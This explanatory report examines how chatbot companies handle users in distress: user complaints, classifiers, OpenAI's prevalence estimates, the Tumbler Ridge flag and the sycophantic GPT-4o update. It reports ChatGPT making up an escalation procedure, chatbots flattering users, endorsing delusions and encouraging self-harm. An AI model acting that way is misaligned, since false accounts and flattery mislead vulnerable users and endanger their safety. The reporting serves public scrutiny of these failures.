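OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. It mentioned referrals to professional help, stronger safeguards on sensitive topics and reminders to take breaks. OpenAI discussed only the model, not the support team, and did not explain why ChatGPT had made up an escalation procedure.

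Journalists seem to get a considered reply from the company more easily than users do. Police shot Alex Taylor after he came to believe that OpenAI had killed his chatbot companion. When he was in crisis, his father had called the police, hoping for a psychiatric evaluation. Most relatives would do the same in an emergency, which means the company finds out later from the news. OpenAI commented on the case to Rolling Stone, saying that it was working to understand how ChatGPT might reinforce harmful behaviour.

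### The emails to Sam Altman

OpenAI's leaders had received a warning about two months before Brooks asked about pi. In March 2025, Altman and other executives began to get puzzling emails from people who were having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. The senders wrote that the chatbot understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

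By their own account, something wonderful had happened to the people who wrote these emails, so a form that asked "What harm did you experience?" would have missed them. Someone had to notice that several strangers had written much the same strange thing in the same month. In drug safety monitoring, this would be a possible signal, and Altman treated it as one. He forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants and asked them to look into it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the reporters that this put the behaviour "on our radar".

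Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report how many emails arrived, or whether anyone replied to the senders or checked that they were all right. At the time, OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Without such a search, the people who received Altman's message could not easily have found out how many other users were having similar conversations.

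OpenAI reacted much faster the following month, when users publicly mocked its April update for absurd flattery. It decided within two days to withdraw the update, though it went back to a March version that Altman also described as too sycophantic. The two problems were closely related, but the flattery was embarrassing and visible to everyone, while the emails came from a few people who were happy with the product.

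By June, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was telling colleagues what his team was doing to make ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users. Employees then told him about difficult experiences their relatives and friends had had. This useful information reached him because those people happened to know someone who worked at the company.

The emails probably contributed to the changes OpenAI made later in the year, but it is impossible to say how much. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, list them among several influences on the company's thinking, including the failed update and a study of heavy users conducted with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The safer default model came out in August, five months after the first emails.

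An even earlier warning came from users of Replika, another company's app, which ran on OpenAI's technology in 2020. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on social media that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. They had no particular reason to tell OpenAI, and many may not have known that it supplied the model. OpenAI's policy researchers came across the problem because they were looking closely at the app.

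Gretchen Krueger, who worked at OpenAI, tested how the company's model handled questions about eating disorders and suicide, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some staff thought it too risky to let Replika use the technology, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. The rule did not give distressed users of other companies' apps a way to reach OpenAI.

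### An email to Character.AI's help centre

Also in March 2025, a Character.AI user emailed the company's help centre to report that a chatbot had turned aggressive. The user said the chatbot had written "you are just a kid who have mental illness, good luck getting help" and told the user to jump off a bridge.

The public learned of this email 19 months later, and only because a state had sued. Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, filed the lawsuit in January 2026 with many of the specific allegations blacked out, then filed an unredacted version on October 7. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) reported on the unredacted version the next day. Character.AI did not immediately respond to Horwitz's request for comment. In January a spokesperson had said the company was "reviewing the allegations", according to Route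 Fifty's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026).

Horwitz does not report what the help centre replied, or whether anyone there looked at the conversation. This report should have been much easier to handle than Brooks's. The user quoted the offending messages, so an employee with access to the account could have looked for them and read what came before. If the quotation was accurate, the chatbot had produced harmful output, whatever its effect on the user. The company could then have removed or changed the character and checked whether it had written similar things to other people. The company also had reason to check the user's age, because the chatbot had referred to "a kid".

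Most of the other examples that Horwitz describes are chat transcripts in which, Kentucky alleges, chatbots encouraged users to starve or cut themselves. The circumstances of these chats are unclear, so some of the users may have been testing the product. The email is more useful for judging the company's conduct because, if it is genuine, Character.AI had it from the day it arrived.

The lawsuit contains some weaker evidence of what the company knew. The Kentucky Attorney General refers to "countless reports" of minors having inappropriate conversations with the chatbots, but cites a press release from Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that rates products for families. The press release can show that the problem was public knowledge by then, but not how many parents had written to Character.AI or how the company responded.

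The lawsuit also mentions a complaint that did produce a result. In 2025 Disney demanded that Character.AI remove all Disney characters, alleging that some of the chatbots were sexually exploitative and dangerous to children. By the start of October Character.AI said it had removed them. Disney was worried about its reputation and could credibly threaten to sue over its characters, whereas a teenager who reports much the same behaviour to the help centre cannot make that threat.

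Users who get nowhere with a company can complain to a public authority, such as the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general. With Character.AI, though, a lawsuit prompted the states to act. Several began investigating after the 2024 wrongful-death suit over a Florida teenager, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Character.AI and Google settled that suit in January 2026, so no trial will reveal what the help centre staff knew.

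Character.AI has since restricted what minors can do on the app, and it is now in bankruptcy proceedings. In October 2026 a coalition of 40 attorneys general asked that any sale of the business protect children and users' private conversations. A buyer would presumably also acquire the old help-centre messages, but it is unclear whether it would read them.

### How many reports arrive?

Outsiders do not know how many reports of harm reach OpenAI or Character.AI, how many come from relatives or clinicians, what share a person reads, or how long a reply takes. The cases above came to light because Brooks kept his transcript and talked to reporters, OpenAI's executives gave interviews, and Kentucky sued. These cases are almost certainly not typical, and it is hard to say whether companies usually handle reports better or worse. Reports that a company handled well would be less likely to end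 up in a newspaper or a court filing.

A rough calculation shows how much staff time it might take to handle these reports. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If one in a hundred of them, or a relative, wrote to the company each week, it would receive 5,600 messages a week. If each took half an hour to read and answer, the company would need about 70 full-time employees. The true number of messages could be many times larger or smaller, and serious cases need far more than half an hour. But for a company that investors valued at $500 billion, cost alone would be a poor reason to leave such messages to automated replies.

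OpenAI and Character.AI could settle the matter by publishing the counts, although Adler warned, in a post that Santa Clara University quotes, that AI companies are more inclined to release material that reflects well on them. A count of answered reports, for example, would have included Brooks's emails. The number of reports received would be more informative alongside the number that a person had read, the number that support had passed to a safety team, and the usual delay at each step.

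## How do companies detect harm that nobody reports?

Even a full count of user reports would leave out everyone who never writes to the company. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend. Her parents knew she was anxious and later depressed, but not what she was telling the chatbot.

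A company has to look for unreported harm itself. It can run classifiers on messages as users send them, analyse samples of conversations later, or survey users about their wellbeing and compare the answers with how they use the product. Only the live classifiers allow the company to help someone during the conversation.

### Reading messages as users send them

The simplest detection method involves no human reader. On its consumer site, Claude.ai, Anthropic uses a small AI model (a classifier) to detect possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm in conversations. When the classifier flags a conversation, a banner appears with a helpline, a chat service staffed by trained people, or resources for the user's country. The classifier also flags fiction centred on suicide and, according to the company's written protocol, users asking how to help somebody else, so a flag doesn't necessarily mean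 that the user seems suicidal. Flagging this broadly seems sensible for a banner, since a novelist who sees one by mistake can ignore it.

*Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes OpenAI's system, which has more stages. Classifiers, larger reasoning models and lists of prohibited material flag conversations that may break OpenAI's rules or point to violence. Trained reviewers then read the flagged exchange with the surrounding conversation and any relevant earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for closer investigation.

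Signs of danger may also be spread across several conversations that each look harmless. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, which the company introduced in May 2026. A specially trained model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT can use them in a later chat if there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time. In its own evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain mistakes about the user.

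The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. They probably would not have helped Allan Brooks much, since his conversations were mostly about number theory.

### Analysing conversations later

A company that doesn't need an answer within seconds can use slower methods and look at whole conversations. It writes down what it is looking for, takes a sample, has a model label each conversation and estimates how common the problem is. People can check some of the labels. The study by Stamatis and colleagues took this approach and found cases that a mental-health chatbot's live classifier had missed.

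A much larger study by Anthropic researchers and outside colleagues, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations. The researchers used Clio, a tool that groups similar conversations and summarises each group, so they didn't need to read individual chats. They rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgements with the chatbot's, or lead the user to act against their own values.

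The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. In some, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution or a user's grandiose spiritual identity, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do. They found some people who had apparently acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and others who regretted sending messages it had written for them.

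Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. This is fairly direct evidence that a company can't rely on ratings to find these cases. Such conversations became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell why. One possibility is that different people were leaving ratings.

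### Comparing use with wellbeing

Neither method shows how users are doing away from the chatbot. To find out, researchers have to ask them and compare their answers with how, and how much, they use the product.

OpenAI looked for unreported harm with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in autumn 2024. Testers of a new, more humanlike voice had begun thanking the chatbot more often, and some told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use it every day. The voice made no difference, but the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, the heaviest users, and their conversations had more emotional content.

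This is hard to interpret because heavy use may make people lonelier, but lonely people may also talk to a chatbot more, and comparing heavy and light users can't separate the two effects. A study of 981 people is also too small for learning much about psychosis, since at a rate of 0.07% it would include fewer than one person with signs of it.

One practical idea from the study was to suggest a break to people in very long sessions. Three employees told the reporters that some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough, and OpenAI set the idea aside until reports of severe harm came in months later. The objection was reasonable, but a break reminder is easy to add, and the company could have tested it on some users instead of waiting.

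### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. That October, its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates of how common those signs were. The table converts these estimates into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users that Sam Altman had announced earlier that month.

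| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of a mental-health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The suicide figures use two definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. One person may also show signs of more than one problem, so adding up the rows would overstate the total.

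OpenAI called the figures an initial analysis and warned that they might "change materially" as its methods and users changed. It gave no margin of error and said that later measurements might not be comparable.

The estimates count signs of distress regardless of cause, so they may include people who were using ChatGPT to look for help. They could also miss people the chatbot harmed. OpenAI's definitions treat an isolated delusion as a less severe sign than psychosis or mania, and the company started with the more severe signs, so it is unclear whether the estimates would have included Brooks.

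The figures are also weekly, which makes it hard to say how many people are affected over a year. The yearly total must be between 560,000, if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, and 29 million, if they were different people each week. OpenAI could narrow the range by publishing a yearly figure.

In OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, rather than ordinary use, its tools departed in some way from the behaviour OpenAI wanted 9% of the time. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* misreported this as an admission by OpenAI that its tools fail to direct people to crisis helplines 9% of the time.

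In February 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) but gave no new estimates of distress. At the October rates, about 630,000 of those users would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Google had released no comparable suicide figure for Gemini by May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Anthropic's results aren't comparable either, because Anthropic counts conversations while OpenAI counts users and messages.

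### Why rare cases produce so many false alarms

Two numbers describe a classifier's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and specificity is the share of unaffected people it does not flag.

If 700 of a million users (0.07%) show signs of psychosis or mania, a classifier with 95% sensitivity flags 665 of them and misses 35. If its specificity is 99.9%, it also wrongly flags about 999 of the other 999,300 users. Only about 40% of the 1,664 people it flags show these signs.

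Specificity makes a very large difference:

| Specificity | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 665 | 9,993 | 6% |
| 99.9% | 665 | 999 | 40% |
| 99.99% | 665 | 100 | 87% |

These accuracy figures are illustrative, as OpenAI's post doesn't include its own. A specificity of 99.9% per user is harder to achieve than it may sound, because the classifier can make an error on every message. If someone sends 100 messages a week and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, that person has nearly a 10% chance of at least one false flag that week, assuming the errors are independent. Keeping that chance down to 0.1% would require an error rate of about one in 100,000 messages.

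The same problem affects estimates of how common distress is. A company that simply counted flags in the example would report 0.17% of users instead of 0.07%. It can correct for this if it knows how accurate the classifier is:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.001664 − 0.001) ÷ 0.949, or 0.07%, the correct rate. If the specificity is really 99.85% but the company believes it is 99.9%, the classifier flags about 2,164 people and the formula gives 0.12%. An error of 0.05 percentage points has raised the estimate by three-quarters. This sensitivity to small errors is probably the best reason to treat OpenAI's figures as rough, and the company warned that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on them.

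To measure specificity that precisely, the company would need people to label a very large number of conversations and agree on the labels. Experts often disagree on such labels. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

### What happens after a flag

In August 2025 a California family sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam Raine, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. In a case like this, it matters whether the company's software recognised the danger and what, if anything, it did next, because detecting a crisis doesn't help anyone unless the company or its software acts on it.

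How many false alarms a company can accept depends on what a flag triggers. A classifier that is usually wrong may still be worth using if a flag only displays a banner, but a mistake can be dangerous if it sends police to someone's home. Companies therefore have good reason to have people review flags before taking the more drastic steps.

But human review takes a lot of work. With 800 million users, the classifier in the example would flag about 1.3 million people a week. At five minutes per person, the company would need nearly 2,800 full-time reviewers. OpenAI does not claim to have a person read every flagged conversation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

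In May 2026, OpenAI began offering to alert a friend or relative when an adult user may be at risk of self-harm. Under the procedure described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team aims to review the case in under an hour and decides whether to send the alert. The alert gives the general reason for concern but nothing from the chat.

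Warning the user first respects their wishes and may prompt them to reach out. But an hour is a long time in an acute crisis, and the alert can reach someone only if the user set it up beforehand. People who have hidden suicidal thoughts from everyone close to them may be among the least likely to do that.

Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can get similar alerts. In July 2026 OpenAI began also sending them when it closes a teenager's account over violent threats or acts. It is hard to judge how well the alerts work. Common Sense Media complained that outsiders don't know how often the system fails to send one or how long the alerts take to arrive. In October the Los Angeles Times covered a report that the alerts had failed in cases involving suicide (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). OpenAI could answer much of this by testing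 the alerts with staged accounts and publishing how often they fail and how long they take.

### The account flagged before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

The most serious dispute over acting on a flag concerns violence against other people. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account. Reviewers read the conversations, and the company banned the user but did not tell the police. Eight months later the user carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which eight people died.

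Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that OpenAI had considered referring the account to the police but had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" its rules required. According to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, the Wall Street Journal found that about a dozen employees had reviewed the account and that some had wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson is a law firm and an interested party, but it says OpenAI confirmed part of the newspaper's report.

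The software worked, and the failure came afterwards. Most people who write about violence to a chatbot never attack anyone, and the reviewers had to decide without knowing what would happen. But if several of them wanted to call the police, the decision was at least close. A rule that requires evidence of imminent planning is also poorly suited to chatbot conversations, because a person can be dangerous without telling the chatbot when or where they will act.

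OpenAI has since accepted much of this. O'Leary wrote that the company had made its criteria more flexible, so that reviewers could refer a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental-health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. She said OpenAI would report the account under the new rules if it found it today. The letter dates the work on the criteria to "several months ago", possibly before the shooting, but doesn't mention a review of accounts banned under the old rules, which would have been a natural step.

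The ban may have done little good because the user had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the perpetrator's name became public. Banning a dangerous user without telling anyone can leave the company knowing less about that person without reducing the danger. O'Leary promised to improve detection of people who return after a ban and to give the Canadian police a direct contact.

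The dispute continued after these promises. In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that employees were warning about OpenAI's failures to report violence, according to AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026). In September British Columbia sued the company in California. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the province alleges OpenAI failed to warn the police and never delivered the reforms it had promised.

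Outsiders can't easily tell how the new policy is working. O'Leary's letter committed OpenAI to work on transparency about its reports to the police. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation, but it gives no number for police referrals over violence.

### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else, partly because they expect no person to read them. The Pulitzer Center describes a woman called Sarah who used to feel "like she read people's diaries for a living". Most users would presumably be unhappy to learn that a stranger had read their chats. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, describes the dispute as one between a developer's responsibility to report threats and its duty to protect users'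 confidentiality.

False alarms strengthen the objection. If reviewers opened every flagged conversation in the earlier example, about 60% of the people whose chats they read would have shown no signs of psychosis or mania. Monitoring could also make harm harder to detect, because users who fear a visit from the police may stop mentioning suicide, write in code or move to a product with no safeguards. It isn't clear how many would do this, but a company could learn a lot by asking its users.

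The most convincing answer companies have offered is to keep people out of the process where possible, as Anthropic does with its crisis banner. Software still reads the message, but it has to do that anyway to write a reply. OpenAI says it limits its human reviewers' access to user information and holds them to confidentiality rules. Its alerts to relatives leave out the conversation, and adults have to opt in. These limits are worthwhile, but users mostly have to take the company's word that it enforces them.

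Research on groups of conversations can protect privacy better, but it limits what researchers can detect and whom they can help. Sharma and colleagues state that nobody viewed user data without permission. But privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts, so they could not follow a person whose beliefs grew stranger over several weeks. A study that hides users' identities also can't be used to help any of them. OpenAI's safety summaries can connect one conversation with the next, but only because the company keeps notes on users who seem to be in danger.

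Stored notes and conversations may also reach people the user didn't expect. OpenAI counted 146 government requests for user content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. Those are small numbers for a product with more than 900 million weekly users, but someone deciding whether to confide in a chatbot might still want to know about them. A company that monitors for distress should at least tell users beforehand what the software looks for, when a person may read the conversation and who else might be told about it.

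## What have the makers of general-purpose chatbots changed?

OpenAI has changed ChatGPT many times since early 2025 to make it safer for people in distress. Outsiders can follow these changes fairly closely because the company has written about some of its mistakes and many of its employees have talked to reporters. Most of the changes came after a lawsuit, a press story or a public embarrassment, though some of the work had started earlier.

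### The April 2025 update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company updates a model by first training it on good example answers. Engineers then score the model's replies with several "reward signals", such as whether a reply is correct, safe and popular with users, and adjust the model accordingly. The April update to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included other changes, such as better use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

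OpenAI ran several checks before the release. The automated test results were generally good, but none of those tests tracked sycophancy, and the safety tests that could stop a release mostly dealt with malicious users. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. The users who got the new version liked it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users of this version, which employees called HH, were more likely to come back every day.

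The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, however, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI trusted the numbers over these impressions and released it anyway, completing the rollout on Friday, April 25. But an A/B test could hardly have revealed the problem, since users tend to like flattery and a sycophantic model should therefore do well. A separate test for sycophancy would have been much more useful, and Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

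Users noticed immediately. One mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged more serious effects, including fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

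OpenAI admitted that releasing HH had been "the wrong call". Its account is unusually frank, but it differs on an important point from what employees told the reporters. The company wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, while three employees said the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. These statements could both be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, but in that case the review missed a problem that staff already knew about.

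The rollback also did not fully solve the problem, because the restored March version was sycophantic too. Going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Allan Brooks began asking ChatGPT about pi in May, after the rollback, so the withdrawn update could not have caused the responses he received.

OpenAI promised to block future releases over personality problems even when A/B results looked good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also wrote that many users now asked for help with very personal matters, and that this had been less common a year earlier. That claim is a little hard to accept, because the company's staff had argued about distressed Replika users in 2020 and had begun studying attachment to ChatGPT in 2024.

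### After the Raine lawsuit

OpenAI made its largest change to the model when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, before Adam Raine's family sued later that month. GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back against delusional ideas. The company said GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental-health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o.

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on August 26 after the lawsuit, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations and that it had sometimes failed to block dangerous content because its classifiers underestimated how serious it was. In one of its examples, a user who has not slept for two nights feels invincible and says they can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might take this for play and reinforce the idea by asking curious questions. OpenAI said it was working on an update that would have ChatGPT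 explain the danger and recommend rest.

The same post listed plans for parental controls, quicker access to emergency services, alerts to a trusted person and possibly a network of therapists that users could reach through ChatGPT. OpenAI released the parental controls in September, including alerts about signs of acute distress. That month it also announced a version with stricter content rules for users it identified as under 18. CBS News' *OpenAI says it is rolling out new safety measures for ChatGPT* reports that the company planned to involve the police in rare cases of acute distress.

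On October 3 OpenAI updated GPT-5 to recognise distress better. More than 170 clinicians helped, including by writing ideal answers and rating replies. ChatGPT also began moving sensitive conversations to safer models and suggesting breaks during long sessions, an idea OpenAI had set aside after its study with MIT.

OpenAI also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies, such as psychosis, to the standard safety tests for future models. This may matter more than the update itself because the tests apply to every later release. In April the company had been researching emotional reliance but had not made it part of the process for deciding whether to release a model.

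At the same time, some of OpenAI's leaders wanted ChatGPT to be more appealing again. In mid-October Altman said that the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that customers could soon choose a friendlier personality. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" that month and told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI was again trying to raise the kind of usage metric on which HH had done well, though none of this shows that it weakened a particular safeguard.

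### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Some users found the new model cold and felt as if they had lost a friend. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026), the company reversed its decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the old model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) adds that only paying subscribers got it back.

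This put OpenAI in a difficult position, because the people who missed GPT-4o most may have included those who depended on it most. Keeping the model available prolonged their exposure to its flattery, but removing it could cause grief. OpenAI began moving sensitive conversations to safer models in October, which was a reasonable compromise, although a conversation can encourage dependence without seeming sensitive.

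The second withdrawal of GPT-4o lasted. OpenAI (2026) announced it on January 29 and removed the model from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. Other companies' software could still use the model. OpenAI's reasons were that newer models now had the qualities people had liked in GPT-4o and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. With hundreds of millions of daily users, 0.1% would be hundreds of thousands of people. Only paying subscribers had got GPT-4o back, so the share among people who could choose it was presumably higher. OpenAI did not give safety as a reason in the announcement.

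OpenAI acknowledged that losing GPT-4o would "feel frustrating for some users", which seems an understatement for people who thought of it as a friend or partner. NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?* (2025) describes online communities, such as the Reddit forum MyBoyfriendIsAI, that had formed around digital partners. OpenAI let these users adjust the warmth and enthusiasm of its newer models but gave them no advice on coping with the loss.

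The settings may bring back some of the original problem. NYU Stern cites research from the Oxford Internet Institute, which found that training language models to be warmer made them less reliable. A company withdrawing a model that people are attached to could give them more notice and suggest other sources of support, without making the replacement equally flattering.

### The measures of 2026

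By February 2026, a California court had combined mental-health cases over ChatGPT into one proceeding, and lawyers had told the court they intended to file more. OpenAI reported this in a post that also announced new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. Over the rest of the year, the company introduced several measures, some of which it had first mentioned after the Raine suit.

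| Date | Measure | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Software that estimates whether a user is under 18 | OpenAI's September 2025 announcement of stricter rules for minors, after the Raine suit |
| May 7 | Trusted Contact, which can alert a person the user has chosen | The August 2025 post, in which OpenAI was "considering" such alerts |
| May 14 | Safety summaries, which carry warning signs from one chat to another | The same post, and the Tumbler Ridge shooting in February 2026 |
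| August 18 | ChatGPT for Teens, with parental alerts about eating disorders | Common Sense Media's poor ratings of ChatGPT for teenagers in autumn 2025 |
| September 23 | MentalHealthBench, a public set of tests | Mounting lawsuits and the teenage launch |

The right-hand column gives the order of events, which does not prove that one caused the other. Some of these measures took a long time. OpenAI introduced alerts to a trusted person more than eight months after first mentioning them. Some of the delay is understandable, since the company had to recruit reviewers and decide what to do about false alarms.

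Even after the launch, users may not have known that Trusted Contact existed. In September, *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026) reported that setting it up could be difficult for someone in a crisis. Because the feature depends on people preparing in advance, it needs to be easy to find before a crisis.

ChatGPT for Teens is a set of settings, instructions, classifiers and interface features for accounts that OpenAI knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT should not use romantic language with these users, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents who have linked their accounts can get alerts about eating disorders, in addition to the earlier alerts about suicide, self-harm and violence.

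OpenAI built MentalHealthBench with more than 80 licensed mental-health experts. The company's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) explains that most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies and left out more ordinary conversations, such as those about stress or a difficult relationship. The benchmark is public, so outsiders can run it on any company's model, which makes it more useful than another set of internal scores.

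### OpenAI's evidence that the changes worked

The most detailed figures are for OpenAI's October 3, 2025 update, which the company evaluated using automated tests on difficult conversations, ratings by clinicians, and estimates from real use.

| Subject | Replies meeting OpenAI's standard in automated tests, August and October versions of GPT-5 | Fall in undesired replies according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Estimated fall in undesired replies in real use, compared with August |
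|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar problems | 27%, then 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77%, then 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50%, then 97% | 42% | 80% |

The automated tests show by far the largest improvement. On psychosis and mania, the share of bad replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of nearly 90%. The clinicians found a drop of only 39%, even though they compared the new version with GPT-4o, which OpenAI considered worse than the August GPT-5. The two results are not directly comparable because the clinicians rated a different set of conversations.

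The gap may be partly due to how OpenAI chose the test cases. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the tests around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. This is a sensible way to find room for improvement, but it makes a low starting score almost inevitable. A model's replies also vary from one attempt to the next, so a new version would probably do somewhat better on its predecessor's worst cases even if it were no better overall.

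OpenAI also used the same written guides to teach the model what a good reply looks like and to track its performance, with an AI model doing the grading. A model trained this way could score well against the guides without its replies being equally good by a clinician's standards. The clinicians' figures are therefore more believable, although the clinicians were also working with OpenAI and often disagreed with one another.

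The estimates from real use don't rely on artificially difficult cases, but OpenAI gave only the relative change. A 65% fall could mean that bad replies dropped from 20% of relevant conversations to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. Without the starting rate, nobody outside the company can work out how many people still get a bad reply.

The improvement was also uneven. In the automated tests on instructions for self-harm, the share of replies that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 80.5% to 89%. The test cases were deliberately hard, but a failure rate of about one in nine is still high for such a dangerous subject.

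OpenAI published less about long conversations. In October 2025 it reported that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It did not define "long" in its announcement.

In May 2026 OpenAI reported that its latest changes had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm, and by 16% in those involving harm to others. Since a score can't exceed 100%, ChatGPT must have given the intended response in at most two-thirds of the suicide and self-harm cases before the changes, or at most half if OpenAI meant percentage points. This is hard to reconcile with 95% reliability seven months earlier unless the new test was much harder, which it may well have been.

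The company also tested cases where the danger became clear only across several conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model in May 2026, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Again, OpenAI did not give the starting scores. Neither the October nor the May figures for long conversations cover delusions, although these often develop over weeks of chatting.

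### What independent testers found

Independent researchers agreed that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o. In October 2025 Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory, told the New York Times that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental-health problems and gave advice suited to the person's symptoms. But she said it could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards in long conversations more reliable. The MIT laboratory that had earlier worked with OpenAI also found that GPT-5 handled simulated crises significantly better, though it still did poorly when users said they felt addicted to chatbots.

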